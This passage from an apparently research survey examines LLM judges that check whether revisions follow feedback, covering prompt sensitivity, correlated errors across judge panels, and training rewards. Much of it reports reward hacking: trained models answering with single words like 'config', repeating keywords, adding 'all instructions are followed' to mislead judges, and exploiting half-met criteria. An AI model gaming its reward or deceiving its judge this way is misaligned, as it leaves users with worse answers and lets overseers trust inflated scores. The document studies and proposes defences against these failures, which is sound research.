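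The compliance checks in *MCJudgeBench* are closer to an incorporation check than any of these tasks. Their verdicts also shifted with the prompt's layout, but the study had no quality judgement to compare them with.

### What several wordings can and cannot fix

Combining wordings can make a judge more accurate as well as more consistent. When Subasic and colleagues averaged the ratings from five wordings of a prompt, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.42 to 0.54 on one dataset, from 0.47 to 0.55 on a second and from 0.49 to 0.54 on a third. They didn't compare this with running one prompt five times, and they acknowledge that the gain may come from repetition rather than varied wording. Averages of five ratings also have fewer ties than single ratings, and having fewer ties can by itself raise a correlation.

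They got even higher correlations, between 0.55 and 0.63, by keeping only the answers that the judge gave under more than half of the wordings. This comparison is less fair because it discards the cases on which the judge was least certain. When the judge had more than two possible answers, 41% of cases had no majority answer.

For yes/no questions, the original wording matched the majority of the five in 94.7% of cases. That figure is hard to reconcile with the low kappas for the same kind of question, but if it is right, voting would rarely change the verdict of an incorporation check. Yagubyan found more benefit from repetition on close quality comparisons, where a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time and a majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Those percentages measure how reliably a given number of runs produces the judge's usual answer, which may be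 wrong.

When a judge's usual answer is wrong, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single run. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a particular revision 70% of the time. The majority of five independent runs will pass it 84% of the time, and the majority of 11 will pass it 92% of the time. Rewording the prompt helps only if some of the new wordings change the judge's usual answer. If the judge overlooks the missing repair cost under all five wordings, it will pass the revision every time.

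Disagreement between verdicts is still a useful warning, as it was in Pan and colleagues' study. Scarinci and colleagues combined all their models and prompts into 21 votes on each product. An expert checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts and overturned none. When the winning label received fewer than half of the votes, it was right only 65.1% of the time. An overseer would still need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because an error that every prompt shares causes no disagreement.

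### Panels of different models

Models from different developers might make different mistakes, and then a panel of them would correct errors that rewording could not. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as correct.

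The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine verdicts were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if they had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

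Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli also tested the panel on preference data, where the judge picks the better of two responses. The correlation was 0.44, which made the nine judges worth 1.99 independent votes. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge. The panel was worth about two votes both on narrow questions about two sentences and on broad questions about quality. Rewording the prompt barely changed that number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

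More complex ways of combining the votes did little to close the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. One method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, and another gives more weight to judges with better records on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which used the correlations between judges to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on the preference data but did worse than a simple majority on another dataset.

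Shared mistakes are also common beyond this panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

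Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated less accurate models, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever they matched the key. A judge that assesses a revision without a reference answer has a similar problem, since it may accept a mistake it would have made itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when models judged written answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The researchers assessed similarity with a measure related to Cohen's kappa that uses the probability each model gives to every option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen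 model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

These results are a reason to avoid using similar models as reviser and judge. The bias may be weaker in an incorporation check, because the feedback supplies some of what the judge would otherwise have to work out. But this doesn't help when the critic makes the same mistake. If the critic, reviser and judge all misread the article and conclude that the bridge reopened in October, every step will appear to have worked.

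Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. The 130 models they studied date from early 2025 or before, so the results can't show whether the trend has continued, but they give no reason to expect panels of stronger judges to be more independent.

A panel protects an overseer against choosing a poor judge, even if it seldom beats the best one. Kohli recounts that Verga and colleagues proposed panels of smaller models in 2024 and found that they outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli's own panel beat its average member, whose accuracy was about 67.5%. The best judge differed between datasets, and finding it takes labelled examples that an overseer may not have.

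Scarinci and colleagues found that their panel beat every individual judge. It agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, while accuracy ranged from 76% to 93% across the model families. With only three votes, three models using one prompt each reached 91.8%, and one model using three prompts reached 89.9%. But the final labels favour the panel. The researchers accepted 89% of them without human review because the panel agreed with the label the generating program had assigned. An expert checked 400 of these accepted labels and found that 3% were wrong. All 21 votes together cost about two cents per product, so even a small gain could be worth paying for.

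Choosing the judges separately for each text might work better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a predictor to estimate, from features such as length and topic, which of ten judges would agree with human experts on a given text. They then averaged the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reliability. This average matched human scores better than any single judge or fixed panel did, and it worked best with about five to eight judges. Kohli's methods kept each judge's weight the same for every item, so they couldn't make use of differences in how well a judge scored different texts. However, Li and colleagues' approach needs human scores for training, and an overseer with enough of them could also use them to choose or correct a single judge.

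Choosing models from different developers offers only limited protection against shared mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, mostly by training simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

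Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to find some shared errors without human labels. It puts a claim and its opposite to both judges separately. For a revision, the claims might be "the revision carries out all of the feedback" and "the revision leaves some of the feedback undone". Only one can be true, so if both judges accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. In tests on models' written answers, this exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors. In the rest, both judges consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as being right.

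### Whether the check and the quality judge fail together

An incorporation check is valuable as a second signal if it catches bad revisions that the quality judge accepts. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of unacceptable revisions that the check and the quality judge pass, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. Using the formula that Gorbett and colleagues apply to pairs of models, the share that both pass is

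p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each passes 30% of the unacceptable revisions, the value of the second signal depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Unacceptable revisions that both pass | Quality judge's wrong passes that the check catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 21% |

An overseer should consider a second signal's accuracy as well as its independence. If a check passed half of the unacceptable revisions and its errors were unrelated to the quality judge's, both would pass 15% of those revisions. With a check that passed only 20%, that share would fall to 13%, even if its errors had a correlation of 0.4 with the judge's.

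The two signals may miss different things. The check can catch a polished revision that ignores the correction, while a quality judge given the article might catch the October revision or the lost sentence about the reopening. Feedback that names the fault also helps the check with the cases that quality judges found hardest in the planted-error experiment, those where the model couldn't have fixed the fault itself. But long texts and vague comments make both judgements harder, and a single model making both has the same gaps in knowledge each time.

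Rewording one prompt five times introduces none of these differences, because the judge gets the same material and answers the same question each time. If the check and the quality judge prove largely independent, one verdict from each could be more informative than several from either.

To measure the correlation, people would first decide which revisions are acceptable, with access to the task and any source material. Both signals have to be scored against this same standard. Otherwise the October revision would count as a correct pass for the check, even though it made the summary worse. The two judges would then assess every revision in separate calls, and the researchers would count how many unacceptable revisions both passed.

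Correlating the judges' verdicts rather than their errors would be misleading. Revisions that follow good feedback are usually better, so even two perfect judges would often agree. Hard cases also cause some correlation between errors. To account for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which produced an average correlation of 0.06, compared with the observed 0.391.

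The experiment needn't be very large. With 200 unacceptable revisions and the 30% rates above, about 18 would pass both judges if the judges' errors were unrelated, and about 35 if the errors had a correlation of 0.4. That difference is well beyond chance. But if only one revision in ten is unacceptable, finding 200 would mean labelling about 2,000. Repeating the test with one model in both roles, and then with two different models, would show how much of the independence comes from the questions and how much from the models.

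Don-Yehiya and colleagues' planted-error experiment shows that the check can catch the quality judge's errors, but it doesn't measure how often both are wrong together. The experiment used the check's verdicts as the standard, so cases where both judges wrongly favoured the same revision counted as successes.

The closest measurement of overlap between two questions put to one judge comes from essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looks for a halo effect, in which a marker's impression of one quality influences the scores for others. Twelve model judges scored several traits of each essay, and the researchers correlated the parts of those scores that a statistical model of the marking left unexplained. The correlation averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. How the judges compared with human markers depended on the method of comparison.

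With a correlation of 0.264, about 15% of the unacceptable revisions in the example would pass both the check and the quality judge, and the check would catch roughly half of the quality judge's wrong passes. These figures are only a rough guide, because the correlation is between trait scores for essays, not pass-or-fail verdicts on revisions. The traits also all concern the same text, whereas the check depends on the feedback and the earlier version too.

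Asking the questions in separate prompts should limit the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason for having judges assess one criterion at a time. However, the judge in Arunkumar V's study rated quality more accurately when one prompt asked both questions, so separating them may reduce accuracy. Even so, if an overseer asks both questions about a revision in one prompt, any mistake in the first answer can carry over into the second.

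## What happens when compliance is the training reward

A fair test of whether an incorporation check is harder to game than a quality score would train two identical revisers, one on each, and compare the actual quality of their revisions. The closest experiments rewarded models for satisfying constraints, as judged by a program or a language model. Many of the models learned to earn the reward while giving worse answers, and most of their methods would probably also work on an incorporation check.

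### How a constraint becomes a reward

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on constraints that a short program can check, such as using a certain word at least five times. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with one or more constraints. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the program rewarded each response for the constraints it met.

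Such a program takes little compute, and flattery can't raise the score it gives, but it checks only the constraints. A response that ignores the request scores the same as a full answer if both meet the constraints. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its price to earn the most profit, and required certain keywords, at least six highlighted passages and 972 words. An overtrained model responded by repeating the keywords in bold, over and over.

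The average scores of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model show the same trade-off. IFEval tests familiar kinds of constraint, IFBench tests kinds that were absent from training, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a model to judge overall quality.

| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints plus a quality model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

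In the run shown in the last row, a general-purpose reward model also scored every response that had earned credit from the program. A score above 7, which was roughly the average, added a point to the reward, and a lower score subtracted half a point. This restored most of the lost quality but erased more than half of the gain on IFEval and three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. That run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 in a typical run, so shorter training may explain some of the difference.

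Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models on a task close to revision, in which the model received a request, an earlier response, and an instruction to rewrite that response to meet a constraint. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 90.2% on rewrites with familiar constraints, compared with 85.2% after training on ordinary prompts. On new kinds of constraint, it did slightly worse (68.6% compared with 71.7%). The program checked only the rewrite, so the model could have discarded everything in the earlier response without losing any reward, and the scores don't show whether it did.

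### What the reward leaves out

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use Bayes' rule to identify the missing part. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

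The first term depends on whether the response meets the constraints, and the second on how plausible the response would be if the request had no constraints. The reward uses the program's score as a proxy for the first term but has no proxy for the second.

The same split applies to revisions if x is the task and the initial response, and c is the feedback. An incorporation check then corresponds to the first term. The second term covers everything else a sensible revision would contain, such as the sentence about the bridge reopening.

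Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of two sizes, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3. Averaged over these five settings, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in every setting. It fell most on constraints about individual words, where the models had started weakest and improved most in compliance.

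The constraints themselves could explain some of this loss. A tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice will be a worse recipe, and the judge rated only how well each response answered the request, not whether it met the constraint. But ratings also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, so better answers were possible within the constraints. One prompt asked for an explanation of some code, with no word repeated more than five times. The original model's explanation kept to the limit and scored 7 out of 10. The trained model's entire answer was "config", which also kept to the limit but scored 1.

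Leading models sometimes produce answers like this too. Quality judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 9.33 out of 10 when it explained a topic without any constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the program's check but scored 2 for quality. This test used a finished model, so it can't show what caused the behaviour. The OLMo 3 family gives better evidence of the cause because its developers released versions from before and after a training stage that rewarded meeting constraints. In all three matched pairs, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. That stage also trained the models on other tasks, which may have contributed.

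### Two ways to reward the rest of the answer

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, estimates the missing term with a frozen copy of the model from before training. It works in four steps:

1. The frozen model responds to each training prompt twice, once with the constraints and once to the request alone.
2. It calculates the average log-probability per token of both responses, given only the request. The value for the constrained response becomes a lower limit, and the value for the unconstrained response becomes an upper limit.
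3. During training, the program scores each new response as before, and the frozen model calculates its average log-probability in the same way.
4. A response between the limits keeps the program's score and gets a bonus of 0.1, provided it met at least one constraint. A response below the lower limit keeps its score but gets no bonus. A response above the upper limit gets nothing.

"No. 0 1 2 3 4" is a very improbable reply to a request for an explanation, so it would most likely fall below the lower limit and miss the bonus. The upper limit is less intuitive, since a more probable response might seem better. Yoon and colleagues showed why it matters by first training Qwen3-1.7B with a simpler reward whose bonus kept growing with the response's probability.

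| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Quality (1–10) | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus unlimited probability bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

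Under the simpler reward, the model learned to exploit the second signal by repeating itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its answers became more than three times as long and were even worse than those from the constraint reward alone.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. It kept about 43% of the gain in compliance without the loss in quality. Models trained with CALIF also beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks that score content as well as form, compared with 14 for models trained on the constraint reward. Penalising changes from the starting model was much less effective. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to bring Qwen3-1.7B's quality back to 3.98, its constraint satisfaction was only 23.00.

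A bonus based on quality ratings from a larger model, used as a judge, also protected quality. With this bonus, Qwen3-4B with reasoning scored 41.00 for constraint satisfaction and 5.32 for quality, compared with 43.33 and 4.95 under CALIF. The judge used the same prompt as the final quality rating, which probably gave this bonus an advantage on quality.

CALIF might not transfer easily to revisions. If the frozen model were given the initial response, it would assign a high probability to a revision that changed only one date. That probability could exceed the upper limit, and the revision would then earn no reward even though it did exactly what the critic asked. Calculating the probability from the task alone might avoid this, but Yoon and colleagues did not test either version on revisions.

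Goldstein and colleagues took a more direct approach by including the answer's content in the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Pyatkin and colleagues' lexical constraints, and separately on their own document-writing tasks, where a model judge also checks what each section covers. Under the purely lexical reward, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of alternate history about China's 1911 revolution with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full marks.

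When content counted towards the reward, median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words scored 0.8 or more. But Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of prompts also differed in format, structure and topic. They therefore trained on a version of their tasks without outlines, which resembled the lexical prompts in form but still differed in topic, and again found no collapse.

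Avoiding a collapse in length is also a weak standard. When tested against human labels, the judge had accepted more than half of the non-compliant cases, so a model could have earned much of the reward by briefly mentioning each required subject. On two outside benchmarks, the model trained with content requirements gained 0.9 and 0.3 points, while the model trained on lexical constraints lost 1.8 and 0.8. These changes are in the expected direction but small.

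### When a language model gives the reward

A program can check whether a summary contains "14 March", but most feedback needs a judge that understands language. The model being trained can then exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the gaps in what it checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the two problems. The rewards came from rubrics, lists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A training judge decided which criteria a response met, and a panel of three stronger models later marked the same responses against the same criteria.

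The paper measured exploitation of the judge by taking the criteria that a model had earned credit for since the last checkpoint and calculating the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

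GPT-4o-mini had looked much safer as a judge before training, when it wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the original model's medical answers. The two percentages have different bases, but they show why a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to its safety as a reward. The problem wasn't visible in the training reward either, which kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also describes hacking as setting in late, and proposes scoring each training step on a random part of the rubric so that a fixed template is harder to exploit.

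A better judge didn't solve the second problem. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the trained model's answers were preferred by the panel on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but without the rubric the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Model judges often favour longer answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter originals is fairly convincing evidence that the answers got worse.

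Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by mainly rewarding additions. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, and under 9% to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. Their evidence is correlational, but the explanation fits the opposite result under lexical rewards, where extra content earned nothing and answers shrank to a single word.

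Feedback on a draft resembles a short rubric, so even a perfect judge of whether a revision followed the feedback would leave this gap. The variety of feedback also offers less protection than one might hope. Getting different comments on each draft should make a single template less useful, but Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics also differed for every prompt.

### Shortcuts a reviser might learn

None of these experiments trained a reviser to satisfy a judge's incorporation check. The table shows how close the observed behaviour comes.

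| Shortcut | Observed | Only expected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the feedback's words | Models reuse the wording of constraints, including when they edit a text | A reviser learns this from an incorporation reward |
| Announcing a change without making it | In training, models claimed to have met every requirement | A reviser claims a specific correction that it did not make |
| Deleting the criticised passage | In training, models dropped nearly all content to stay within a limit | A reviser cuts a passage to end a complaint about it |
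| Carrying out half of a request | In training, judges credited half-met criteria and models exploited this | A reviser does the easier half of a comment |

In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied how models copy from constraints. Researchers often create constraints by having a model extract them from an existing article, which can make them very specific. For example, a constraint might require a named student association to appear as the organiser of a protest. A model can satisfy it by repeating the name, without making the association part of the story. Sharma and colleagues therefore also created more general constraints that two similar articles both satisfied, such as describing the role of student or community groups.

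One test for superficial compliance was to cut each finished article to a quarter of its length with a summariser and check the constraints again. GPT-5 Mini's news articles met 89.7% of the specific constraints at full length but only 48.4% after summarising. The figures were 86.6% and 41.9% when the model edited an existing article, which is closer to revision than writing a new one. More of the compliance with the general constraints survived summarising (62.7% for edited articles).

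The test exaggerates the problem, because a short summary has little room for 39 constraints. Sharma and colleagues checked this by asking for articles written short from the start. GPT-5 Mini met 78.8% of constraints in full articles, 37.1% in short articles and 29.3% in summaries, so length alone could explain about 42 points of the 50-point drop from full articles to summaries. For Llama 3 8B, length could explain only 10 of 25 points. The test also doesn't suit precise corrections, since a good summary may leave out a date that the reviser corrected properly. Sharma and colleagues used the test only to evaluate models, and acknowledge that they haven't tried it as a training reward.

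Repeating the feedback is sometimes the right revision. If the critic writes, "It should be 14 March", copying the date is the correction. Repetition is a problem when the comment asks for something it doesn't contain. For example, a reviser told to explain why the repairs took so long might add that they "took a long time for several reasons" without giving any of them.

There is stronger evidence that models can learn to claim success. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that models in early training runs added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. The final method gave either full reward or none, so one persuasive sentence could make the difference between them. The researchers added a criterion requiring the response to be free of artifacts such as wordy self-evaluation, and say that this and a similar criterion fully solved the problem in their experiments.

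Judges can also give credit without being told that a task is done. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the credits it had given the intact responses, and GPT-5.4-mini still awarded 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge passed a response that said only that guidelines differ between regions. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but the rates are probably too high for that to be the main explanation.

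In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge separately scores whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it, and only the lowest score is used. Removing these evidence checks from their full method lowered results by 1.22 points on one medical benchmark and 2.59 on another. An overseer of revisions can catch false claims that a passage was changed more simply, by using a program to compare the two versions, though this doesn't show whether the change was good.

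Deletion is the easiest way to satisfy feedback when the feedback is a complaint about something in the text. If a comment says that a paragraph is confusing, deleting the paragraph removes the confusion. The one-word answers show how far training can push this, since an answer that short can hardly break a limit on repetition. The AI agents that corrected planted errors in scientific papers deleted only one of the errors, but that was a test of existing agents, not a training run that rewarded removing errors.

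Doing only part of what was asked may be the most common shortcut, because it doesn't require deceiving the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the panel rejected. In 32.9%, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some. In another 21.1%, the judge accepted a passage that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Weak and strong judges made nearly the same mix of errors, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. A judge could easily make the same mistake with a comment that asks for both the right date and the cost of the repairs. Splitting the comment into two checks should help, but a reviser could still skip the harder request if the reward is the average of the two.

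Even without training, a reviser can benefit from a judge's mistakes by revising until the judge accepts a version. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of revisions that ignore the feedback, and its errors on successive attempts are independent, a reviser that never follows the feedback would get a pass within five attempts 67% of the time. This effect is expected rather than observed, and the closest evidence concerns overall quality. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, judges often preferred uncorrected responses that had been through a second round of general polishing.

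### Whether a quality score would be any safer

People have known for years that models can game overall-quality scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which training a model to raise a learned quality score eventually lowered its score from a second model that represented the true goal. A quality score should be much less vulnerable to one-word answers, but length, polished style and flattery can raise it. The reward model that put a long, orderly and wrong answer in the 99.8th percentile evidently gave too much weight to length and style.

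Asking a language model a narrower question doesn't remove these weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the exploits that appear under rubric rewards. A judge that checks whether a revision followed a precise comment, and sees both versions, should be less swayed by style, but the rubric results make this far from certain.

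The experiments above don't settle which reward is safer, because none of them trained matching models on compliance alone and on overall quality alone. Yoon and colleagues came close, but they always added their quality judge's bonus to the constraint reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the criteria and training method fixed and changes only how the reward combines the criteria, by scoring them separately, in groups whose criteria must all be met, or as a whole checklist. With separate scores, a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward from easier ones. Similarly, a reviser could ignore a serious factual mistake and make up the reward by fixing four typos. But even the whole-checklist score depends on the checklist, so this paper doesn't compare compliance with a general quality score either.

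In theory, a narrow reward should teach the requested change faster. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyses a judge that compares two responses on K equally important criteria and gives a single verdict. A difference on one criterion then counts for only 1/K of its size, and the verdict carries only about 1/K² as much information about that difference as a verdict on that criterion alone would. With five criteria, that is roughly 4%. This argument is about learning speed and does not address safety. If the judge misreads the one criterion it is checking, the model should also learn to exploit that mistake faster.

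This difference in speed makes equal optimisation hard to define. After the same number of steps, a reviser trained on the incorporation check might have changed much more than one trained on a quality score, and so had more chance to go wrong. It would be fairer to train each reviser at several strengths and compare them at equal distances from the starting model, or at equal rates of following the feedback. Yoon and colleagues' experiment with the penalty on change compares methods this way, by measuring how much compliance each gains for the same quality. For revisions, people would need to rate the results with the source material in front of them, because a model judge would probably favour the reviser trained on a similar judge.

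## Training critics by whether the revision followed them

Researchers can also train the critic to write feedback that leads to better revisions. Feedback is hard to score by itself, so they usually score it by the revision that follows. Most check only whether the revision is correct or better than the initial response, which doesn't show whether the feedback contributed to the improvement. Kim and colleagues, who tested the effect of mismatched critiques, also check whether the reviser followed the feedback.

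### Where a check can fit

Most critique-and-revise systems work in roughly the same way:

1. A model writes an initial response to the task.
2. The critic reads the task and the response, and writes feedback.
3. The reviser, usually the model that wrote the initial response, reads all three and writes one or more revisions.
4. A judge or a program assesses the revisions. The system then stops or sends the latest version back to the critic.
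5. During training, the results become examples or rewards for the critic, the reviser or both.

An incorporation check could serve five purposes in such a system, and each has its own risk if the check is the only test:

| Use of the check | What it decides | Risk if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among revisions | Which revision to keep | It keeps a revision that followed mistaken feedback |
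| Filtering training data | Which examples to train on | It keeps obedient revisions that made the text worse |
| Rewarding the critic | Which critiques become more likely | The critic asks for trivial changes |
| Rewarding the reviser | Which revisions become more likely | The reviser stops refusing wrong feedback |
| Deciding when to stop | Whether the reviser has dealt with the comment | The system stops while other faults remain |

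Scheurer and colleagues used the check for the first purpose in 2023, but other tests are more common for the other purposes. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, filtered training data by keeping a weak model's critique of a stronger model only if the stronger model's revision was correct and the critique was relevant and useful as guidance. They added the second condition because a correct revision can follow a critique that was vague or unrelated to the improvement.

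The second test uses the critique and the initial response but not the revision, so a relevant critique passes both tests even if the reviser ignored it and found the right answer independently. An incorporation check could catch some of these cases. It is unclear how common they are, because Jin and colleagues compared critique-guided revisions with fresh attempts rather than with revisions made without a critique.

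Rewarding the reviser for incorporating feedback would also reward it for accepting wrong feedback. *ReCrit* (2026) avoids this by rewarding changes in correctness instead. A model answers a science question, receives supportive, neutral or opposing feedback chosen at random, and answers again. A reward based only on the final answer would give the same score to a model that abandoned a correct answer and one that was wrong both times. *ReCrit* distinguishes these cases by scoring the four right/wrong combinations of first and second answers separately. The method requires a way to mark answers right or wrong, which most writing tasks lack.

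### How TAIScore works

Kim and colleagues designed their reward, TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), for writing and research reports. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the initial response, the critique and the revision. It then gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- **Validity:** is the critique accurate, specific, important and possible to act on?
- **Uptake:** does the revision follow the critique?
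- **Targeted improvement:** is the revision better on the point that the critique raised?
- **Faithfulness:** do the critique and the revision keep to the original instruction?

The uptake score measures whether the revision followed the critique. After giving all four diagnostic scores, the judge gives a final score from 1 to 10, and only this score trains the critic. Under the prompt, the judge should give a high score when the critique identifies an important, fixable problem and the revision improves by following it, and a low score when the critique is vague or the revision improved for unrelated reasons. No formula combines the diagnostic scores, so the judge decides how much uptake matters, and its weight may vary from case to case.

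The critic writes four critiques of the same initial response, and the reviser writes one revision for each. Training then compares the four final scores. Suppose the bridge summary, with its wrong closing date, received these critiques and scores:

| Critique | Final score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| "The closing date is wrong. It should be 14 March." | 9 | +1.34 |
| "The cost of the repairs is missing." | 7 | +0.45 |
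| "Say more about the repairs." | 5 | −0.45 |
| "Improve the flow." | 3 | −1.34 |

The relative score is the final score minus the group's average (6 here), divided by the group's standard deviation (2.24). Training makes critiques with positive relative scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the size of the score. If all four critiques had scored 9, the critic would have learned nothing from them.

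Comparing critiques of the same response also helps isolate each critique's effect. If the reviser would have improved the summary by about the same amount whatever the critic wrote, that improvement raises all four scores and mostly cancels out. But each critique gets only one revision, so a good critique can still score badly if the reviser happens to revise poorly.

### Why uptake alone would reward trivial feedback

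If the reward depended only on whether the revision followed the feedback, the critic could get the full reward by asking for easy changes. For the bridge summary, it could write, "Replace 'found' with 'discovered'." The reviser would comply, but the closing date would still be wrong. Training would then favour this critique over a harder request that the reviser only partly carried out.

The other three diagnostics guard against this. The critique about "found" should score low on validity, because the word choice is unimportant, and low on targeted improvement, because the new word is no better. Faithfulness covers easy requests that lead away from the task, such as adding a joke to the end of a news summary.

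Some evidence suggests that uptake and usefulness can diverge. Before training any critics, Kim and colleagues tested smaller and larger ones on 1,000 writing prompts, keeping the initial response and the reviser the same. With Qwen3-8B as the reviser, replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one lowered uptake by 0.22 points on a 10-point scale but raised the improvement in the response by 0.09. The pattern was the same with the 4-billion-parameter reviser. In the other three comparisons, both measures rose, uptake by no more than 0.04. These differences are small, but in two of the five comparisons, rewarding uptake would have favoured the less helpful critic.

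In one example, the reviser had to rework a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and themes. The smaller critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the reviser did most of this, scoring 8.75 for uptake. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. The judge rated this critique higher, but the reviser adopted only pieces of it and scored 3.50. Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the pattern, so the contrast is sharper than usual.

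Uptake also depends heavily on the reviser. Giving the same critiques to a larger reviser raised uptake by 1.00 to 1.76 points, far more than any change of critic did. An overseer therefore can't use uptake scores to compare critics that worked with different revisers.

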